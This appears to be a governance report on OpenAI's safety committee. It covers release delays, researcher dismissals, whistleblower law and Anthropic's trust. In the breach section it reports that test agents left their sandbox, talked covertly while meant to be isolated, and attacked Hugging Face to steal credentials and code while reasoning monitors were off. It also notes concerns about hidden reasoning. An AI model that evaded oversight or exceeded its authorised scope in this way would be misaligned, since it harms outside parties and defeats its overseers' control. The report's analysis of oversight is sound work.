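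| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

If the members named in 2024 are still on the SSC, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman serve there with Kolter and Christiano, which makes the committee noticeably more independent than the rest of the board. Not For Private Gain's list includes only one of the committee's four members at the time, D'Angelo, but five of the six other directors. However, three of the committee's five members also owe duties to the company.

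A director who runs one of OpenAI's customers has a weaker conflict of interest than one who works for OpenAI. The head of a bank may want better models quickly, but he also has good reason to want them secure. The American stock exchanges' independence rules would probably disqualify few directors with such ties. The New York Stock Exchange's limit is 2% of the customer's revenue, so a bank with revenue of $15 billion could pay OpenAI $300 million a year and its chief executive could still qualify as an independent director of OpenAI. These rules could soon matter, because OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or earlier.

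D'Angelo still has a conflict of interest over Poe, but he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, which is better evidence of willingness to oppose management than there is for any other member.

### Kolter and Christiano

Kolter's job at Carnegie Mellon gives him an income and a reputation that don't depend on OpenAI. When he joined the board, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that he was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan and chief expert at the engineering company Bosch, and had been chief data scientist at the software firm C3.ai. His role at Gray Swan deserves the most attention because the company specialises in AI safety and security and could win work from OpenAI or its competitors. A committee chair with a role in such a company should disclose any contract and stay out of decisions about it.

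Fortune reported in 2025 that Kolter had attended OpenAI's launch party in 2015. In Martha Stewart's case, the Delaware Supreme Court thought this kind of contact too slight to cast doubt on a director's independence. Kolter's research also counts in his favour. In 2023 his team showed how to bypass the safeguards of language models automatically, which suggests that he does not assume developers' protections are sound.

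Christiano has a closer connection to OpenAI. He led its work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback. He left in 2021, so he meets the American exchanges' three-year limit on past employment, but the British code's five-year limit would have been close. His former role may make him sympathetic to old colleagues, but it also helps him notice when a technical briefing has left something out. When they announced his appointment, neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Christiano said whether he still holds any financial interest from those years.

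He also remains a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. The Foundation announced that, in his government role, he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This prevents him from helping the government judge a company he oversees, but it also means the government loses his expertise on evaluations. The recusal doesn't limit what he can do on the SSC.

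*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Christiano stressed that these numbers were rough expressions of his beliefs. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote this on the day he announced his appointment, so he wasn't trying to please management. Investors might suspect him of being too ready to stop a release, as Altman's supporters suspected Helen Toner.

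Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He asked outsiders to judge all AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his reputation shouldn't count for much in OpenAI's favour, and outsiders need to know what the committee has done.

### Two formal requests for delay

In 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever stopped a release. On 12 May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's unsuccessful suit against OpenAI. According to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, he said there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had often asked for more information before its final review and that this had delayed other models. He also testified that nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority.

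Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has used its power. He was under oath, but he was testifying about his own work and OpenAI was a defendant. The testimony that Not For Private Gain reports includes few details, so it isn't clear how long the delays lasted or what they cost OpenAI. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that management didn't mind.

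Outsiders also need to know how many models the committee reviewed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an independent committee formally delays one release in five, and a captured committee delays one in twenty for show. For an observer who starts out 50% sure of independence, the odds that the committee is independent after two delays in *n* reviews are

(0.20/0.05)² × (0.80/0.95)^(*n* − 2).

She should be about 80% sure that the committee is independent if it did ten reviews, but only about 42% sure if it did twenty, because an independent committee would probably have objected more often over that many reviews. The informal delays count in the committee's favour, but Kolter didn't say how many there were either.

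OpenAI could publish how many reviews the committee has held, how many delays it requested and how long each lasted. It would have to delay publishing some details that might reveal a model's weakness or the company's commercial plans, but a yearly count would reveal very little. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include a fuller account in the first annual mission report that the attorneys general require.

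### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, programs that act on their own to complete a task, inside a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The warning signs began two months before the attack, according to the sequence that Not For Private Gain compiled from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

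- On 12 May agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed such messages that month but didn't understand their significance.
- On 27 June OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to the tests. They advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July.
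- The agents found another way to communicate. Over a weekend that month, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where they stole credentials and copied private code.
- Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised only after this that its own models were responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI later acknowledged that the systems it uses to monitor models' reasoning were not running during these tests. It published a technical report in August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the agents' behaviour.

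The SSC had authority over what went wrong because it oversees safety in both the development and release of models. It could have required the company to stop the tests or monitor them properly. But the known decisions of 27 June and 7 July were operational, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about them. Management may have kept the problems from the committee. The members may have known and done nothing, through poor judgement or unwillingness to interfere. Or they may have demanded changes that the company failed to make. Each possibility would call for a different reform, so which one occurred matters more than the fact that a breach happened under the committee's watch.

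A company also faces different legal risks for internal tests than for releases. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. California can fine OpenAI for violating this framework, but the framework mostly covers models released to customers, according to Not For Private Gain. The Preparedness Framework does cover models used internally. That left the SSC as one of the few bodies with clear authority over an internal test before it harmed anyone outside the company.

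OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the breach. A board committee is a better choice for this than the managers who ran the tests. However, the investigation should also cover what the committee itself knew, and members who served through the summer would then be checking their own work. Oracle avoided this problem by choosing two directors who had joined after the disputed share sales. Christiano joined after the breach and could lead that part of the inquiry, with help from outside lawyers or researchers.

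In a letter on 4 August, several states told OpenAI to preserve material on how it oversees the safety of its tests (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2026). The request also covered any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards, including more human monitoring. Minutes in which the SSC discussed the tests would be covered too, and board minutes were the main evidence against Blue Bell's directors.

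### What critics and OpenAI make of the committee

Not For Private Gain sees "early warning signs" that the Foundation isn't overseeing the company as closely as the agreements were meant to ensure. It credits OpenAI for Kolter's two delays and rates the power to halt releases as "compliant". It rates the supply of resources, the independence of the company's board and the promise to consider only the mission as "potentially noncompliant". The group opposed the restructuring from the start, so its reading of doubtful evidence tends to favour the critics.

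The group's evidence is uneven. The breach shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but careless engineers could have caused that even if no director put profit first. The evidence on resources is more persuasive. The SSC's members work part-time, and the group found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive that September. A few part-time directors can't follow hundreds of tests, so they depend on managers to tell them which ones matter. A small staff of engineers who reported only to the SSC could have read the incident reports from May and June.

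Taylor, who chairs both boards, also gave testimony in the Musk trial that critics can cite. Asked whether the nonprofit employed people to research AI safety, he answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He may not have been thinking of the SSC, since the question was about researchers, but the description is odd because the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit and can stop the company's releases.

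The OpenAI Foundation takes a different view. Taylor welcomed Christiano's appointment as a way to strengthen both the board's oversight and the committee's work, and the Foundation described him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. It argued that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions make its governance stronger. The appointment supports that argument because Christiano had the expertise and frankness an overseer needs, but it doesn't answer the complaint about staff.

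### The decisions about Astra

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was a clearer test of the committee's power over releases. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, and paused some of the model's training and testing. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and formally classed Astra as critical on 1 September. AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the release to selected customers began on 3 September.

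OpenAI was supposed to change the framework before any model reached the critical level, because the 2025 version set out no safeguards for such models. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI classed Astra as critical without making that change. The company added protections, including isolated test environments, stronger encryption and more monitoring, but it chose them as the need arose. The SSC has approved the company's safety framework since 2024, so it could have insisted on a new version before the release. It could also have reasonably decided that the added protections were good enough. Not For Private Gain's account of the Astra decisions identifies no action by the committee.

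OpenAI made the opposite decision about its next model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. One would hope for this decision from an independent safety committee, and it probably cost OpenAI money. But a chief executive might make the same decision on his own, to avoid another breach or a lawsuit. The cancelled release is therefore good evidence that OpenAI sometimes puts safety before revenue, but weak evidence about the SSC. Kolter testified in May, before the decision, so his testimony doesn't cover it.

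### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the breach. He had approved the restructuring a year earlier, and several groups had since urged him to re-examine it. One coalition asked him to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance provides "independent oversight of the nonprofit assets", according to a press release from the Economic Security Project.

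The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment "without proper oversight". It blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and claims that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

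In these passages, "oversight" mainly means engineers and monitoring systems supervising tests. The complaint's opening paragraphs, which summarise the state's case, don't mention the SSC. They name both the OpenAI Foundation and the company as defendants and refer to them together as "OpenAI". Lawyers often group defendants this way, so it doesn't prove that the state considers the Foundation captured by the company it oversees. But California, which relied on the Foundation in October 2025 to restrain the company, is now suing both.

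Bonta sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than for breach of the memorandum. He asks the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 on each defendant for every violation.

In one passage of the complaint, Bonta's lawyers warn of a "meaningful risk" that AI soon leads to an irreversible loss of control, and they attribute the warning to current and former OpenAI employees. The same sentence appears in Christiano's statement on joining the board. If the lawyers took it from there, they were using an SSC member's words as evidence against the Foundation he helps govern.

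Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state therefore considers the scope of the problem unknown. If the allegation is true, the regular meetings promised in the memorandum didn't give California the information it needed, and the state had good reason to stop relying on OpenAI's internal checks.

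In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He described an "extensive and transparent effort" since the breach, including technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. He added that OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

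Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also entered other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious. But his reply is about what the company did after the attack and doesn't address the question about the SSC, which is what its members knew beforehand. If the lawsuit proceeds, California can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over the committee's minutes, and it can question Kolter under oath about May and June.

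## Safety staff at OpenAI: reporting lines and the dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) depends on people inside the company for its information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the warning went to executives who had a schedule to keep, and it isn't publicly known whether it went any further.

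### Whom the head of safety answers to

A director can vote against the chief executive and keep her seat until those who elect the board remove her. A head of safety, by contrast, is an employee whose boss sets her budget, influences her pay, decides which of her findings to pass upwards and can usually dismiss her. If that boss also runs research, he is responsible for both producing new models and making them safe, and he may settle a conflict between the two before any director hears of it.

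OpenAI adopted a structure like this in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left and the company placed the safety department under a vice president of research and safety. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, identifies Mia Glaese as that vice president.

There is a reasonable case for combining the two departments. Safety researchers need early access to new models and a share of the computing power. A manager in charge of both departments can give them these, while a separate team may get neither. In 2024 Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Fortune later reported that the team never received it. When Leike resigned that May, he wrote that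 his team had sometimes struggled for computing power (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

Banks keep their risk staff close to the business but also let the head of risk go directly to the board. Under Federal Reserve rules, the chief risk officer of a large American bank reports to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommends that the board approve any dismissal of this officer and that the bank disclose it and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Internal auditors likewise report to the board's audit committee.

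OpenAI could copy this by having its head of safety report to the SSC as well as to the vice president, and by requiring the committee's consent to appoint or dismiss her. She would still depend on colleagues' goodwill, and might hesitate to bypass her boss. But the committee would no longer have to wait for research managers to decide a problem was worth mentioning.

This arrangement protects only the head of the department. A bank's managers can dismiss an ordinary risk analyst without asking the board, and the three people OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 were closer to that analyst's position than to the department head's.

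### The dispute over visible reasoning

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it for signs that a model is about to misbehave, and OpenAI's staff used it to work out what the agents had done at Hugging Face. In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper, with Jasmine Wang as a co-author, arguing that developers should preserve this ability, which they called monitorability. All three later worked on safety at OpenAI.

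By the summer of 2026, Balesni and some colleagues feared that developers would build models that did more of their reasoning out of sight. They proposed that companies agree not to build such models, and Balesni says he discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version of the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first.

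Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the breach. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the scope of METR's work caused friction inside OpenAI. OpenAI says Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak says he argued that METR would get too little access. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak wrote to him through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, a private messaging app.

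On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

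### What each side says

The researchers say that OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. This is what they say it told them, and how they answer:

| Researcher | Reason that OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a normal security precaution |
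| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had support from senior staff and removed sensitive details |
| Jasmine Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

All three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being a source for The Information. Korbak and Balesni think OpenAI really dismissed them for their safety work. Korbak had spent months warning colleagues that they were losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning.

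OpenAI's research leaders gave the company's fullest answer in a statement on 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They wrote that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

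OpenAI hasn't said publicly which information the three mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's inbox in itself. Wang says the inbox was the only reason she was given, so her case is the hardest to understand from outside. The researchers have also heard rumours that they shared a memo meant for the board. They say that nobody at OpenAI raised this with them and that they believe the rumours rest on a mistaken assumption.

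### What outsiders can't determine

The published statements don't establish whether confidential information left OpenAI or how clear the rules were. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work went on, whereas OpenAI says its policies are clear. Both could be partly right, since a ban on revealing a model's design can be clear even when nobody has decided which app staff should use to communicate with an auditor.

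The three were among the company's most outspoken safety researchers, but that doesn't prove they were dismissed for speaking out. An employee who often talks to outside safety groups is more likely both to be outspoken and to break a rule about outside contacts, so the three could have lost their jobs for either reason. OpenAI also had a real secret to protect. Even Anthropic, which in October agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, told its own employees not to share model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

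OpenAI had also tolerated their criticism before. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. This makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed him just for criticising it, though he may have become more inconvenient once he helped decide what METR could see.

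The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees for similar conduct. The dismissals would look like retaliation if colleagues who had never criticised the company also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs. If OpenAI had previously dismissed such uncritical employees for similar breaches, its account would be much more convincing. Only someone with access to the investigation's files could make this comparison. Even then the answer might be mixed, because a manager can have a valid reason to dismiss a critic and also want the critic gone.

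### A letter to three oversight bodies

On 8 October the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter they had already sent to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They told all three that they were writing because the bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

The three recipients don't have equal power. The SSC can halt releases. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, so it could hardly overrule managers about a dismissal. The Mission Advisory Council is also advisory, as its name indicates, and the letter doesn't describe its members or powers.

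The researchers made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its September promise to let outside safety assessors work inside the company, and not use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.
- It should keep allowing open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, and write clear rules for how they may work together.

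The dismissed staff didn't ask for their jobs back or a review of their dismissals, which made their letter easy to agree with. The day before it became public, a research leader wrote in a memo to staff that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. As thezvi points out, OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant to follow them.

Both the memo and the public statement came from research leaders, although the researchers had written to the bodies that are supposed to check management. No reply from the SSC or independent review of the dismissals is publicly known. The committee may regard the dismissals as a personnel matter outside its authority. However, Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI has said the SSC oversees, so the committee has good reason to ask why they were dismissed.

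The SSC could appoint an outside lawyer to read the files, interview the three researchers and look for comparable cases. The lawyer could publish a conclusion with reasons without revealing anything about Astra's design. OpenAI could object that this would expose private employment matters, but the people whose privacy is most at stake have already discussed their dismissals in public.

In their letter of 29 October, led by Greg Casar of Texas, the twenty House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November.

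### Why a justified dismissal can still silence people

Suppose that an engineer finds a safety flaw and will report it only if she puts her chance of losing her job afterwards below 5%. She thinks that a company that retaliates dismisses 20% of the people who raise such concerns, and that a company that doesn't retaliate dismisses 1% of them, for unrelated reasons. If *r* is the probability she gives to working for a company that retaliates, she puts her risk at

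0.20*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*).

At first she thinks retaliation unlikely and sets *r* at 10%. Her estimated risk is then 2.9%, and she would report the flaw. After the company dismisses three outspoken colleagues without a full explanation, she raises *r* to 30%. Her estimated risk rises to 6.7%, and she does not report the flaw. In this example the company had good reasons for the dismissals and has never retaliated against anyone, so her real risk was 1% throughout.

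A denial from the company barely lowers *r*, because a company that had retaliated would issue one too. Thezvi argues that OpenAI needs to send signals that are hard to fake, while accepting that it may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain itself in full. For example, it could promote someone who has publicly criticised it, or agree to the review described above. Clear rules on outside contacts would also help, since an engineer who knows what is allowed has less to fear from an honest employer. But rules can discourage contact, as the terms for Apollo Research's embedded assessors may do.

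Earlier disputes give OpenAI's staff some reason to start with a high *r*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, says that OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. In February 2026, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Each case may have an innocent explanation, but colleagues who never hear one will probably see a pattern.

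The first evidence of an effect on staff came from the people OpenAI had dismissed. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. He is in a good position to hear this, though people who think the dismissals were fair are less likely to contact him. Outside the company, Casar said on the day the news broke, before OpenAI had named anyone, that it looked as though the company was "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

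### Those who resigned

When Leike resigned in 2024, he cited computing power but also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI and that the company wasn't on course to solve the hardest problems in time. Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they would keep strengthening their safety work to match each new model and would delay releases if necessary. OpenAI disbanded Leike's team and spread its work across the company. Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left by that August, including co-founder John Schulman.

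David Robinson's departure reveals more about OpenAI's written safeguards. In his three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases. Outsiders rely on documents like these when they rate the company. On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic headlined "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding the problems and then strengthening the safeguards. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argued that this makes regular failures inevitable, and more serious as models improve. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slower planning.

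OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company was working to keep its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra five days before Robinson's essay appeared. But one cancelled release doesn't rebut Robinson's complaint, which was about how the company normally works.

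According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought that changing OpenAI from the inside was next to impossible because everything moved so fast. He also argued that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. Robinson knew the framework well and still had little hope of change from within, so other safety staff may feel the same. However, he does not directly assess the SSC in his essay, and Leike left shortly before the committee existed.

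People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff. Satisfied employees rarely explain in public why they stay, and some who leave unhappy say nothing. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares, which were often most of their pay. Public criticism from those years may therefore understate how many people left worried. Even so, the dissatisfaction of those who left overstates how worried the staff were as a whole.

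Some evidence comes from employees who stayed. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of a July 2026 petition that called for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research could catch up. Far fewer have resigned in protest. But the petition addressed the whole industry and the US government, so an employee could sign it and still trust the SSC.

An anonymous survey would be much better. Someone outside OpenAI could ask all its safety staff each year whether they would report a serious problem, to whom, and whether they would expect to suffer for it. If the survey also asked whether staff thought the SSC would act against management, the answers would measure the committee's perceived independence directly. The SSC could commission one without management's agreement, since the OpenAI Foundation is entitled to the resources it reasonably needs.

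### Legal protection for whistleblowers

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking AI companies to let researchers raise safety concerns, internally and publicly, without fear of retaliation (The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024)). California met part of this request with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in late September 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

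SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 itself. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or another such employee with authority to deal with the problem. The law could therefore protect a researcher for warning his managers about such a danger, but not for sending the same warning to an outside research group such as METR. The definition of catastrophe is also narrow, requiring a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

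The burden of proof favours an employee who reaches court. If she shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would then need to produce the kind of comparison with other employees that it has so far kept private.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and share the reports with their directors at least every quarter. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, is entitled to whatever OpenAI's directors regularly receive, so he should see these reports even if a research manager would rather he didn't. He could also compare the number of reports made before and after October 2026. After three such dismissals, he would have reason to suspect that a sharp fall meant people had stopped reporting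 problems, though it might also mean that OpenAI had fixed them.

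## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023 as a check on themselves. Its trustees are a small group of outsiders who own no Anthropic shares and can elect four of the company's seven directors. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trustees can't halt a release. Their influence depends on whom they elect and what those directors do.

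### A share that elects directors

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can normally replace directors who put the public good too far ahead of profit. Anthropic's outside lawyers described a remedy in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Together with Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's own account, their article sets out the mechanism:

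1. Anthropic amended its charter to create a special class of shares, called Class T, which only the trust may hold.
2. Class T shares let the trustees elect and remove certain directors.
3. The number of those directors rose in stages, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, until they made up a majority of the board.
4. The trust's directors vote with the others on whatever reaches the board, including who should be chief executive.

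The trustees therefore can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade their directors to do it, or replace those directors with people who would.

Anthropic chose the first five trustees. According to Anthropic, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors "in consultation with Anthropic". This arrangement protects a trustee from dismissal by management, but it is unclear how much management's opinion affects the elections. A one-year term gives much less security than the 14 years of a Federal Reserve governor. The ban on owning shares doesn't rule out fees, and a trustee who valued them would have a reason to stay on good terms with whoever decides on reappointment.

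The 2023 design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority grew as the trust gained directors. Anthropic presented this override as a safeguard in case the untested arrangement worked badly.

### Who serves, and for how long

In October 2026, the trust had four trustees, and three directors it had elected were in office. The list of trustees comes from *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), and the list of directors comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong forum post.

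| Name | Position | Since | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Trustee and chair | 2023 | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | June 2025 | Runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | July 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | October 2026 | Astrophysicist and former dean of science at Harvard |
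| Vacant | Trustee | August 2026 | |
| Reed Hastings | Director | May 2025 | Co-founder and chairman of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Director | February 2026 | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director | April 2026 | Runs the drug company Novartis |
| Vacant | Director | May 2026 | |

The other three directors before the listing were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026, according to Asia Today's *클로드 개발사 앤트로픽, 제약사 노바티스 CEO 이사 선임…AI·건강 시너지*, giving the trust its fourth director and a majority. The trust lost that majority about a month later, when Jay Kreps, who had held one of its seats since 2024, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October.

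That vacancy left three directors on each side. According to loops, the charter lets the chief executive break a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. For almost five months, while Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Dario Amodei could therefore have decided a split vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control. The trustees may have wanted time to find the right person, but they could have kept the majority by appointing a caretaker director in the meantime.

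### The trustees' ties

Shah is the only founding trustee still serving. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano had left by spring 2024. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*.

For about a year after Christiano left, Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees, and all three had links to effective altruism. Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, and Bahl's charity, Evidence Action, had received large grants on GiveWell's recommendation. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

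None of this gave the three a financial interest in Anthropic's success. People with similar beliefs about AI may even have been more willing to slow it down. But three people from one small movement could share blind spots, and a member of the founders' social circle might have found it awkward to vote against them. Delaware judges would want to know how close the friendships were before giving such ties much weight.

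The trustees appointed since 2025 come from national security, law, economics and physics. Bernanke's reputation and career don't depend on Anthropic, so he has little need of its approval. Daniela Amodei told Kahn that Stubbs has a record of following data "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". His part in discovering that the universe's expansion is accelerating is some evidence of his independence from her, but her praise is not.

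Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from the trust to Anthropic raises the clearest concern. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became a trustee in January 2026 and planned to return to Stanford University that summer. In August he left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he favoured the company as a trustee, but the hope of such a job could make a trustee lenient. A cooling-off period like the one for American auditors would restrict Anthropic's hiring very little, since the company could still hire anyone who had not recently been a trustee.

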